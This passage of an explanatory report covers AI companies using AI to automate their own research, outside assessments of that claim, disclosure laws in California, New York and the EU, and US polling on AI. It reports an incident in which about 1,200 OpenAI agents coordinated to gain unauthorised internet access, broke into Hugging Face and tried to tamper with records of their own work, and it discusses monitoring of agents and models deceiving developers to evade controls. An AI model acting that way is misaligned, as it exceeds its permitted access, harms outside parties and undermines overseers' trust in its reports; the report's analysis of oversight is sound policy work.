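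Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that this made the findings harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might also give others "a roadmap" for going faster. These are reasonable grounds for not publishing the details, but they don't explain why more outside experts couldn't read them in confidence. Anthropic does plan to give evaluators from several organisations long-term access, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

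METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The article also mentions some disagreement within METR about the findings. McCandlish said that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions. METR depended more on Anthropic for data, since Anthropic chose the tasks in its index, ran the tests and withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. If Anthropic also trained its models with such tasks in mind, the index would exaggerate their progress.

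The assessment covers only Anthropic. OpenAI's estimate of 16.4 points a year, against Epoch AI's 14, suggests a much smaller speed-up than Anthropic's. The two companies' results aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's index is different and METR compared Anthropic with its own past. Epoch AI's figure also covers a period that overlaps with OpenAI's, so it may already include some of the acceleration. An assessment of OpenAI with the same level of access would help show whether Anthropic is unusual.

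Google and Meta have said less about how much of their research AI does. Sergey Brin gave no measurement when he spoke of the "RSI treadmill", and Pistillo and colleagues take their figures for the share of work from Anthropic and OpenAI. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that AI companies should rely on independent evaluators to ensure that models are safe. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an earlier study for which it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. But that study examined whether AI agents could start operating without people's knowledge, not how much research they did.

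### Are the figures marketing?

Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic, then valued at almost $1 trillion, published its June figures while preparing to sell shares to the public. A claim that its product is speeding up its own improvement would appeal to investors. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's account, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. OpenAI has similar reasons to appear ahead.

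The companies say they are informing the public about a serious risk. OpenAI wants the law to require all developers to publish this kind of information, and says its reporting doesn't mean it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement. Both companies also chose to publish results that make their models look worse. Anthropic included the test in which its models won only 20% of the time, and OpenAI included its agents' 25% success rate at one kind of coding.

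METR's estimate is the best answer to the charge that Anthropic's claimed speed-up is marketing. This outside estimate was no lower than the company's own from six weeks earlier, which was 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. Marketing probably did influence when Anthropic published its figures and which ones it put first, but the evidence doesn't suggest that the company invented the acceleration.

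### What the companies measure well, badly and not at all

Companies can measure their own use of AI fairly well, because their systems record who wrote each line of code and how long each agent ran. But these measures are becoming less useful. Pistillo and colleagues warn that the measures have reached their limits or soon will, and a share of code already above 90% can't rise much further. Fixed tests also stop being useful for comparing models once the models reach the maximum score.

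The effect on progress is much harder to measure. Estimates range from a 17% difference on OpenAI's index to a doubling at Anthropic, and nobody has recently run an experiment in which a frontier developer's researchers work with and without AI on randomly chosen tasks. Such an experiment would slow down the researchers working without AI. It would also miss some of the benefit, because a company organises its work differently when everyone has agents.

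Some of the most important information is missing altogether. An average such as 26% could hide a line of research in which AI already leads every task, so Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report such cases separately. They also want to know how much computing power agents can use on experiments without asking anyone, and which decisions companies will always leave to people.

It is also unclear how well people catch agents' mistakes. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and passes about 50 to people. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how many problems those reviewers miss. They suggest planting deliberate flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the software and the people, much as airport security agencies project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens.

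No one outside the companies has confirmed how much computing power goes to safety. Anthropic reported that safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July, or about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. METR's assessment was originally going to include a check of this amount, but the check was dropped midway.

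## What must companies tell governments and the public about AI doing AI research?

No law in California, New York or the European Union requires a company to report how much of its AI research is done by AI. All three regulate the dangers of models that companies use internally, but companies can comply without giving any figure for automation. Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to measure.

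### Why outsiders find out late

A company can use a new model for its own research well before releasing it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a public release produces information even if the company discloses nothing, because users report problems, researchers run tests and journalists write about the results. Internal deployment produces none of this. The internal version may also be riskier than the public one, because staff sometimes use a version that complies with any request, and may let it change the company's code or start training runs.

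In August 2026 Anthropic described a model, "Model 2", that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, as thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's report covered events only up to July 15, a month before it came out.

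On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the gap between what AI can do and what people can control is widening, citing more than two dozen sources. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models are far more capable than their public ones. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. That might protect the public from misuse, but it would also avoid most existing disclosure rules, which apply only when a model is released. In 2025, as many as 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected companies to increasingly reserve their best research models for internal use.

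### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

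These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires the framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and explain how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively" internally. Kwon and Casper object that the law doesn't define "extensively", so it is unclear when research on a model becomes use of it.

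The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The office doesn't automatically receive the test results behind them, and Kwon and Casper found nothing in the law that would let it independently verify the summaries.

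A company could write an honest summary that leaves out automation. For example, AI might go from doing a quarter of the company's research to three-quarters within one reporting period. If the company judged that the risk of catastrophe was still low, it could report that judgement without mentioning the change.

Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most types of incident count only if they cause actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but this counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

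A 2026 incident shows how much the law leaves to interpretation. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be taking hacking tests separately, coordinated and gained unauthorised access to the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their own work. Because no injuries were reported, the incident would probably fall under the law only if the tampering counted as deception and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This incident had a victim outside OpenAI, but if agents quietly altered the results of an experiment, there might be no outsider to notice.

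The law's whistleblower protection is narrow too. It covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who saw AI taking over a training team's work might not qualify. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Covered employees can report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company. The law wouldn't protect them for talking to journalists, such as those at Axios. California's general whistleblower law still applies to everyone else who reports a violation.

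SB 53 gives companies' promises some legal force, because California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a large developer breaks its own framework. But this depends on which document the company designates as its framework. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Its promise to halt development at the Critical level is in a different document, the Preparedness Framework, so it is doubtful whether California could fine OpenAI for breaking that promise.

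OpenAI's designated framework also limits its coverage of internal use to "some cases", and only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. In the law, that risk is one example of what a framework must cover, so OpenAI's framework looks narrower than lawmakers intended.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its rules on frameworks and internal use are almost the same as California's but give the state somewhat more control. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a company to get the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services if it wants to submit internal-use summaries less often than every three months. Companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15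 days in California. The office may also share the internal-use summaries with other government bodies, whereas California's law explicitly allows this only for incident reports and employees' reports.

Large developers must register with the New York office every two years. The state therefore knows which companies to watch, but not which models they are using internally. Kwon and Casper also note that RAISE has no whistleblower protection.

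Illinois went further on July 6, 2026, when its governor signed the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Audits could show whether a company keeps its promises, but they would be less helpful for tracking the automation of AI research if the company had never promised to measure it.

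### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can sign a code of practice that explains how to comply and sets extra duties for the most capable models. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to satisfy this code. The framework lists four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which it says self-improvement could cause. It ranks models by what they can do, such as whether they match a human expert on long projects, so a model's rank doesn't show how much of OpenAI's research it is doing.

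Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers internal use. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls this an open question. The argument for coverage starts from the definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system for the developer's own use. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, adds that a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. On this reading, a company whose staff use a new model as a coding agent would be covered even if it never sold the model. Kwon and Casper find this argument convincing, but they rely heavily on Pistillo's work, so their agreement adds little independent support.

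The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service. It also exempts systems developed and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A company could argue that a model which only does AI research qualifies for the second exemption. Kwon and Casper reply that this exemption is meant for uses such as building models to study safety, and that speeding up the development of commercial products doesn't qualify.

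Their reply is persuasive for a model that already does everyday work for the company, but less so for one that has just finished training and is still being tested, because the other exemption describes testing before use. The code asks signatories to manage risk throughout a model's life, including during development, but it applies only to models that the Act covers.

Even if the Act does cover internal use, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to see little about internal models beyond a high-level description of the company's procedures, because the code requires a full report on a model's abilities only when the model goes on the market. This seems to conflict with their reading of the recital, since the full report should also be due if internal use counts as putting a model on the market.

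The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines. The Commission could use these powers to learn a lot about the automation of AI research, but it would first have to know what to ask for.

| Law | In force | What regulators receive about internal use | Maximum fine |
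|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, usually every three months | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, usually every three months | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | A description of safety procedures and reports of serious incidents, if the Act covers internal use | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

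California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the frontier developers.

### Proposals to measure automation

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports from companies. These would cover what share of research contributions comes from AI and how quickly the companies' software is becoming more efficient. Companies would also report how they divide research spending between people, computing for experiments and computing for AI researchers. Economists need the spending breakdown to estimate r, the returns to research effort, and judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely. Other reports would cover how companies decide to expand internal use, where AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and any incidents.

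They also suggest having independent experts test models before internal deployment, or placing inspectors inside some companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already does at nuclear plants. This would address a weakness that Kwon and Casper find in periodic reports: a company can retrain an internal model every day and give it new tools. Each change may look too small to report, even if the changes together make the model much more capable.

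Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures. One is capital's share of research spending, which should rise as companies spend less on researchers and more on the computers that replace them. If a company spends $4 billion on staff and $6 billion on computing, the share is 60%. But the share would also rise if the company ran bigger experiments or chips became more expensive, even if automation didn't change. Partly for this reason, they recommend using several measures together. For example, if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while people found more defects in its work, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

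They recommend confidential reporting to governments for four of the measures: capital's share of spending, how companies use their computing power, AI's part in high-stakes decisions, and attempts by AI to subvert the company's controls. Governments could then publish totals for the whole industry. But there are only a few frontier developers, so a company might be able to work out a lot about its rivals by comparing the totals with its own figures.

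OpenAI wants federal rules, and has said the law should require all developers to publish information about how AI is speeding up their research. Its policy blueprint is more cautious. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by thezvi, quotes its proposal that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, set standards for independent assessments that give policymakers "ongoing visibility" of progress towards recursive self-improvement. The assessments would inform officials, but not necessarily the public. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but could not block a release.

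In return, federal law would override state laws on the same risks. thezvi welcomed much of the blueprint but worried that Congress might weaken the state rules and then never return to the subject. He also thought million-dollar fines were far too small. California may act before Congress does. On November 18, 2026, it recommended legislation that would include ongoing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

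### The case against disclosure

Companies have real secrets to protect, including how they train and test their models. Kwon and Casper accept this, but note that banks, drug companies and nuclear plants already give regulators sensitive information in confidence. SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, as long as they describe the kind of information they removed and why. Publishing a figure such as the share of research done by AI would reveal much less than publishing a training method. Anthropic and OpenAI have already published figures of this kind, which makes it hard to argue that all such figures must stay secret.

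Security is a more serious objection. A government file listing each company's strongest internal models would be valuable to foreign spies, and each extra copy could leak. But withholding this information from governments doesn't secure the models themselves. Kwon and Casper argue that competition pushes companies to use new models quickly and to spend too little on protecting them. Regulators can't check for this if they don't know the models exist. To reduce the risk of leaks, they could collect only summary figures at first and inspect sensitive material on the company's premises.

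Disclosure could also encourage rivals to go faster. Anthropic gave this as a reason for removing evidence from METR's assessment, and it is a good reason to keep methods private. The effect of publishing headline figures is less clear. News that a competitor's progress has doubled might persuade another company or country to take more risks. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive military lead could provoke pre-emptive action. They still favour sharing information about incidents and early warnings between countries, because governments that must guess at each other's progress may assume the worst. No evidence yet shows whether disclosure would do more to provoke rivals or to reassure them.

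The measures might also mislead. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that many of them lag behind events, and that it is unclear what value should count as too risky. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which its published figures on automation would trigger limits. If a high figure brought legal consequences, companies would have more reason to adjust how they count, and a small change of definition could keep a figure like Anthropic's 26% below a legal limit. Standard definitions and outside audits would make this harder. Even a flawed measure could reveal a sudden change if every company calculated it the same way.

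Broad regulation could burden harmless research, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse its powers to slow down every company except a favoured one. This is a stronger argument against letting officials halt research than against requiring companies to report on it.

Confidential reporting is therefore easier to defend than full publication, but the public would learn little from it unless governments published some of the information. From January 2027, California must publish yearly summaries of safety incidents and employees' reports, but the law doesn't require it to publish anything from the companies' reports on internal use.

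## What does the public know about AI and about what the companies are trying to build?

Nearly all American adults have heard of AI, and about half say they have heard a lot about it. Fewer understand how chatbots work. No pollster appears to have asked whether people know that AI companies use AI to build AI, or whether they have heard of recursive self-improvement. The claim that the public is unaware of self-improving AI therefore rests on indirect evidence, such as a 2024 poll in which 44% of Americans said they hadn't known that leading companies were trying to create superintelligence.

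Someone who has heard a lot about AI or uses a chatbot every day may not know how chatbots produce answers or what their makers plan to build next. A poll about one kind of familiarity with AI is therefore poor evidence about the others. The polls described here cover only the United States, and people in other countries may know more or less.

### Having heard of AI

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asks American adults how much they have heard or read about AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share answering "a lot" rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025. In February 2026, 48% of 5,119 adults answered "a lot" and another 48% answered "a little". Pew removed a short introduction from the question that year, so the 2026 figures aren't strictly comparable with earlier ones.

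Awareness of AI seems to have levelled off in early 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 adults each on how much they had heard, read or seen about AI. In February and March, 45% answered "a great deal" or "a lot". In June and July, 43% did, a difference well within the margin of error. Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* shortly before the second survey, but any effect on general awareness was too small to detect.

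Young and highly educated Americans have heard the most about AI. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* found that in 2025, 62% of adults under 30 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and older. The share among adults under 30 had nearly doubled in three years. Among people with postgraduate degrees, 60% had heard a lot, compared with 38% of those who had at most finished high school.

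These answers don't show what people have heard. Pew asked people which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten mentioned chatbots, and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, warns that surveys about AI are hard to interpret because the concept is varied and shifting.

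The results of a Gallup survey depend heavily on how AI is defined. According to iHeart's *AI Poll Finds Most People Don't Realize They're Using It* (2025), an estimated 99% of Americans had used a product with AI in it during the past week, but about two-thirds didn't realise it. The products included navigation apps and social media feeds, as Tech Brew (2025) explains, and the survey of 4,000 adults was backed by the Telescope Foundation, a non-profit that says it promotes responsible technology. Someone who doesn't think of a navigation app as AI may use the word more narrowly than Gallup does. The result is very weak evidence of whether people understand language models.

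### How much people feel they know

For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,562 adults between April 3 and 7 and asked, "How much do you feel you know about AI?" Twelve percent answered "a great deal", 35% "a good amount", 34% "just some" and 17% "hardly anything". People born from 1997 onwards felt best informed, with 67% choosing one of the top two answers, compared with 11% of those born before 1946.

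When Quinnipiac University (2026) repeated the question the following March, the share giving one of the top two answers was 45%, essentially unchanged from 47%. Yet the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had never used it fell from 33% to 27%. Americans as a whole were using AI more but did not feel better informed about it. This may be because using a chatbot requires no technical knowledge, or because the technology is changing as quickly as people learn about it.

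The wording of these questions makes a big difference. In a March 2023 poll of 2,052 American adults by the research company Public First, 51% said they could explain what AI was (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023, *What does the public think about AI?*). A year later, the company found that only 32% were confident they could explain how modern AI models worked. The second question is much harder, so understanding didn't necessarily fall.

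The 51% figure may overstate how many people understood AI. In the same 2023 poll, only 54% said AI could play chess at a human level, decades after a computer beat the world champion. People may have skipped items on a long list, but a result this low suggests that many who felt able to explain AI had only a vague idea of what it could do.

### How chatbots work

Recognising AI is easier than understanding it. Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* found that many Americans recognised common uses of AI, though fewer identified all six in its quiz. In April 2026, 34% of Americans correctly told YouGov that "LLM" stands for "large language model", and 48% weren't sure. Daily users of AI did slightly better, at 41%. Neither the quiz nor the vocabulary question tests whether people know what happens inside a chatbot.

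A more useful test is whether people know that chatbots make things up, and when this happens. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults online in October 2025, asking how much they agreed with a series of true and false statements.

| Statement (paraphrased) | Correct | Neither agreed nor disagreed | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
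| A definitive answer from AI might still be wrong (true) | 74% | 20% | 5% |
| AI connected to the internet never makes things up (false) | 68% | 24% | 9% |
| AI may get a factual question wrong (true) | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| AI always tells the truth if the prompt is well written (false) | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| AI makes things up only when someone misuses it (false) | 49% | 36% | 15% |

Most people know that AI can be wrong, and 53% said they had seen it give a wrong answer that sounded real. They are less sure why. Nothing in a language model's training guarantees that a fluent answer is true, so careful prompting can't guarantee it either. Only half of respondents rejected the idea that it could.

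People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, so the survey probably slightly overstates how much the public knows about the first and third items. For the false statements, the same tendency would make people look less knowledgeable than they are. Between 20% and 36% of people chose the middle option on each item, and many of them may not have known the answer.

Respondents were also divided on whether generative AI systems, which produce text or images, "can only do what humans tell them to do". About 42% agreed and 33% disagreed. The statement is ambiguous, since an agent might follow an instruction but choose steps its user never thought of. Still, someone who believes it literally would find it hard to imagine agents that design their own experiments, as Anthropic's did in April 2026.

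Knowledge of AI also goes out of date. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reported that Americans thought models were best at mathematics and worst at sounding sympathetic, and noted that this was almost the opposite of the truth. Models have since become very good at mathematics, so people who gave the wrong answer in 2024 and never changed their minds would now be right about mathematics.

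### Claimed knowledge and test scores

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) provides the best comparison between what people claim to know about AI and what they actually know. It surveyed 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. For each ability on a list, respondents said whether AI already had it, when AI would get it, or whether it never would. Bryson Gillette counted the correct answers and classed 12 to 16 as a high score and 7 or fewer as a low one.

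Most people knew that AI could recommend films and translate text. Just under half knew that it could deceive people, and fewer knew that it could act to avoid being shut down.

| | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Said they had a basic understanding of AI | 45% | 42% | 35% |
| Said they had a working knowledge of AI | 35% | 31% | 24% |
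| Wanted expert-level AI never, or only once confirmed safe and controllable | 71% | 58% | 45% |
| Wanted superhuman AI never, or only once confirmed safe and controllable | 72% | 64% | 49% |

High and moderate scorers described their own knowledge in almost the same way. Low scorers were more likely to say they had no knowledge, but only 13% of them said so. How often people used AI also predicted their scores poorly, except that more of the low scorers had never used it.

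People who called their knowledge of AI advanced or expert gave answers like those of low scorers on Bryson Gillette's test. Forty-six percent of them supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, compared with 39% of low scorers. In a 2025 Quinnipiac poll, 39% of people who felt they knew a great deal about AI thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time, compared with 7% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. People who claim to know a lot about AI therefore tend to be more favourable towards it, although high scorers on Bryson Gillette's test tend to be more cautious.

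Some self-described experts may well be overconfident. Others may work in the industry and have good reasons for their views. Still others may have rushed through the survey and ticked answers almost at random, which would give them low scores and might also mean they ticked "expert" by accident. There is a hint of this among people who work in AI. Fifty-two percent of them supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both.

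The test favors people who distrust AI. Such a person might guess that AI can already deceive people and resist being shut down, and would score two points without knowing any of the evidence. They would probably also want strict limits on AI, so some of the link between high scores and caution may come from the choice of questions. The survey also can't show whether learning about AI changes anyone's mind.

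The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored and published the survey, also had an interest in the result. It campaigns for limits on advanced AI and organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. It contrasted the public's caution with companies that say they are "racing" to build human-level systems and beyond. This interest is a reason to look closely at what respondents were told before they gave their opinions, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

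### What the companies are trying to build

Public First's May 2024 report contains the most direct measure of whether people know the companies' goals. When Public First told Americans that many leading AI labs were trying to create a superintelligence, 44% said they hadn't been aware of this. OpenAI had announced its plan for controlling superintelligence ten months before the report came out.

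The other 56% did not necessarily know. Some may have been unsure, and others may have claimed to know already what the pollster had just told them. The figure is two and a half years old, and the companies have become much more open about their goals since then. In the report's foreword, the director of the Center for Data Innovation complained that the media regularly vilified AI and hoped that public support would grow. His interest was the opposite of the Future of Life Institute's.

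Many people may also have misunderstood how far the companies were from their goal. In the same report, 28% of Americans believed that an AI as smart as a human already existed. More than 40% thought an AI would need to feel emotions to be as smart as a human. Emotions aren't part of what the companies mean by the term, so people may be imagining something quite different when OpenAI talks about building AI that is smarter than people.

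The poll also asked which jobs AI or robots would be able to do within 20 years. Computer programming was near the top, but people were much less convinced that AI could do the work of scientists. AI research involves both kinds of work, so this is some of the better indirect evidence about how the public sees self-improvement. Many Americans in 2024 could apparently imagine AI writing the code for a new model, but found it harder to imagine AI deciding which experiments to run. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 often made a similar distinction.

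More people now give an opinion on those leading AI development. In April 2025, Quinnipiac asked whether the people and organisations leading it represented respondents' interests, and 54% said they didn't know enough to say. By March 2026 this had fallen to 46%, while the share who said these leaders did not represent their interests had risen from 37% to 47%. The share who felt represented stayed at 5%. People could have formed this opinion without learning anything specific about the companies' plans, so the change doesn't show that the public is better informed.

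A September 2026 poll is better evidence that the companies' warnings have reached people. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 adults, in which 69% said they had been following reports that leading AI companies wanted slower development and more oversight. Again, some people may have claimed to follow news they had only glimpsed. Even if the true figure is much lower, a large share of the public probably knows that the companies are worried about their own technology.

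People who saw only the headlines may not know why Anthropic argues for being able to slow down. Its argument relies on AI speeding up its own development, but they might think the companies were worried about hacking or jobs. Even people who follow the subject closely can't find out some facts, such as how much of Google's or Meta's research AI does.

### What nobody has asked about self-improvement

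Bryson Gillette's survey comes closest to asking about self-improving AI. It told respondents that superhuman AI could improve its own capabilities and design even better AI systems, and that many researchers think it might arrive within months or even weeks of expert-level AI. Respondents then judged a list of possible risks, and 64% thought the risk of systems "improving beyond human intervention" was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

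The survey is useful evidence of how people react when they hear about self-improvement, but it can't show how many had already heard of it, because respondents were given an explanation first. Few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, although the survey's description included that possibility. The others may have considered the argument and rejected it, or may not have found it believable on a first hearing.

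The other evidence suggests that most Americans probably don't know the details. Only a third can say what "LLM" stands for, so it would be surprising if more than a small minority knew that OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 or that Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its research and development. The general idea that AI helps to build AI is much simpler and could be far more widely known. Most of the relevant figures came out after June 2026, so older polls couldn't have measured whether people had heard of them.

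A good poll would include separate questions on whether people think AI companies use AI to write code, whether they think AI chooses any of the companies' experiments, and whether they have heard of plans for AI to build its own successors. These questions would come before any explanation. The poll should also include a made-up term, to find out how many people claim to have heard of things they haven't.

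For example, suppose 30% of people said they had heard of recursive self-improvement, and 20% said they had heard of a term the pollsters had made up. If 20% of the people who don't know the real term also claim to have heard of it, the true share would be (30 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 12.5%. Without the invented term, the pollsters would report 30%, more than twice the true share.

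## How worried is the public, and why do polls give such different figures?

About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, a share that has hardly changed since 2023. Estimates of how many fear for human survival range from about a quarter to almost three-quarters in polls from 2026, mostly because pollsters asked different questions. Very few voters rank AI among their top issues, even if they think it will probably cause human extinction.

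### A jump in 2023

In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It was the sixth time Pew had asked the question.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
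| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The group with mixed feelings shrank by 10 points and the excited group by 5, so most of the newly concerned probably had mixed feelings before. Pew's 2021 question began by describing AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, but Pew dropped the description in 2022 and got nearly the same result.

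Young adults are an exception to the plateau. Among people under 30, the share more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026 (Tynes, 2026, *Young Americans grow more wary of AI as job fears rise*). Pew's question also doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so someone whose mild worry has turned into dread would give the same answer as before.

Quinnipiac University's figures shifted later. In April 2025, 44% of adults said AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and 38% said it would do more good. By March 2026, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. The September figures were essentially unchanged, at 53% and 34%. Between the first two polls, the share expecting more harm rose by 11 points, while the share with no opinion fell by seven and the share expecting more good fell by four.

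Pew's figure rose by just two points between June 2025 and June 2026, perhaps because its question has a middle option. Someone with mixed feelings who came to expect slightly more harm than good might answer "harm" to Quinnipiac but still answer "equally" to Pew. This would be a wording effect, a difference in survey answers caused by the wording of the question or the answer options offered.

Both pollsters found growing worry about jobs. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. In Pew's polls, it rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

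### How many fear for human survival?

Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico between September 13 and 15, 2026. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to the 63% in Politico's headline finding. Two weeks later Quinnipiac announced that 73% were very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival.

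Other polls gave much lower figures. In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos asked people to rate a series of risks, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, an online magazine, ran between May 29 and June 3. The lowest figure comes from Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, which describes a survey of 300 people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for studies. The sample wasn't representative, and the question didn't mention AI. The table also includes an October poll of voters by Reuters and Ipsos, reported in CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

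| Poll | Question (paraphrased) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | Which three events are most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years? | 24% named AI |
| The Argument | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% high |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Could AI get out of control and risk the future of humankind? | 62% yes |
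| Politico | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

An open question measures what comes to mind unprompted. Someone who thinks nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change are all more likely than AI to end humanity would leave AI off a list of three threats, even if they considered it a serious one. The Existential Risk Observatory counts such people as unaware of the risk, which is too strict a test of awareness.

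Far more people express worry when a pollster asks about a single danger. They don't have to weigh it against anything else, and being asked about it suggests that it is worth taking seriously. Quinnipiac's wording also sets a low bar for concern. Someone who saw a 2% chance of AI wiping people out could reasonably be concerned that it "could potentially" do so, but would not call it likely.

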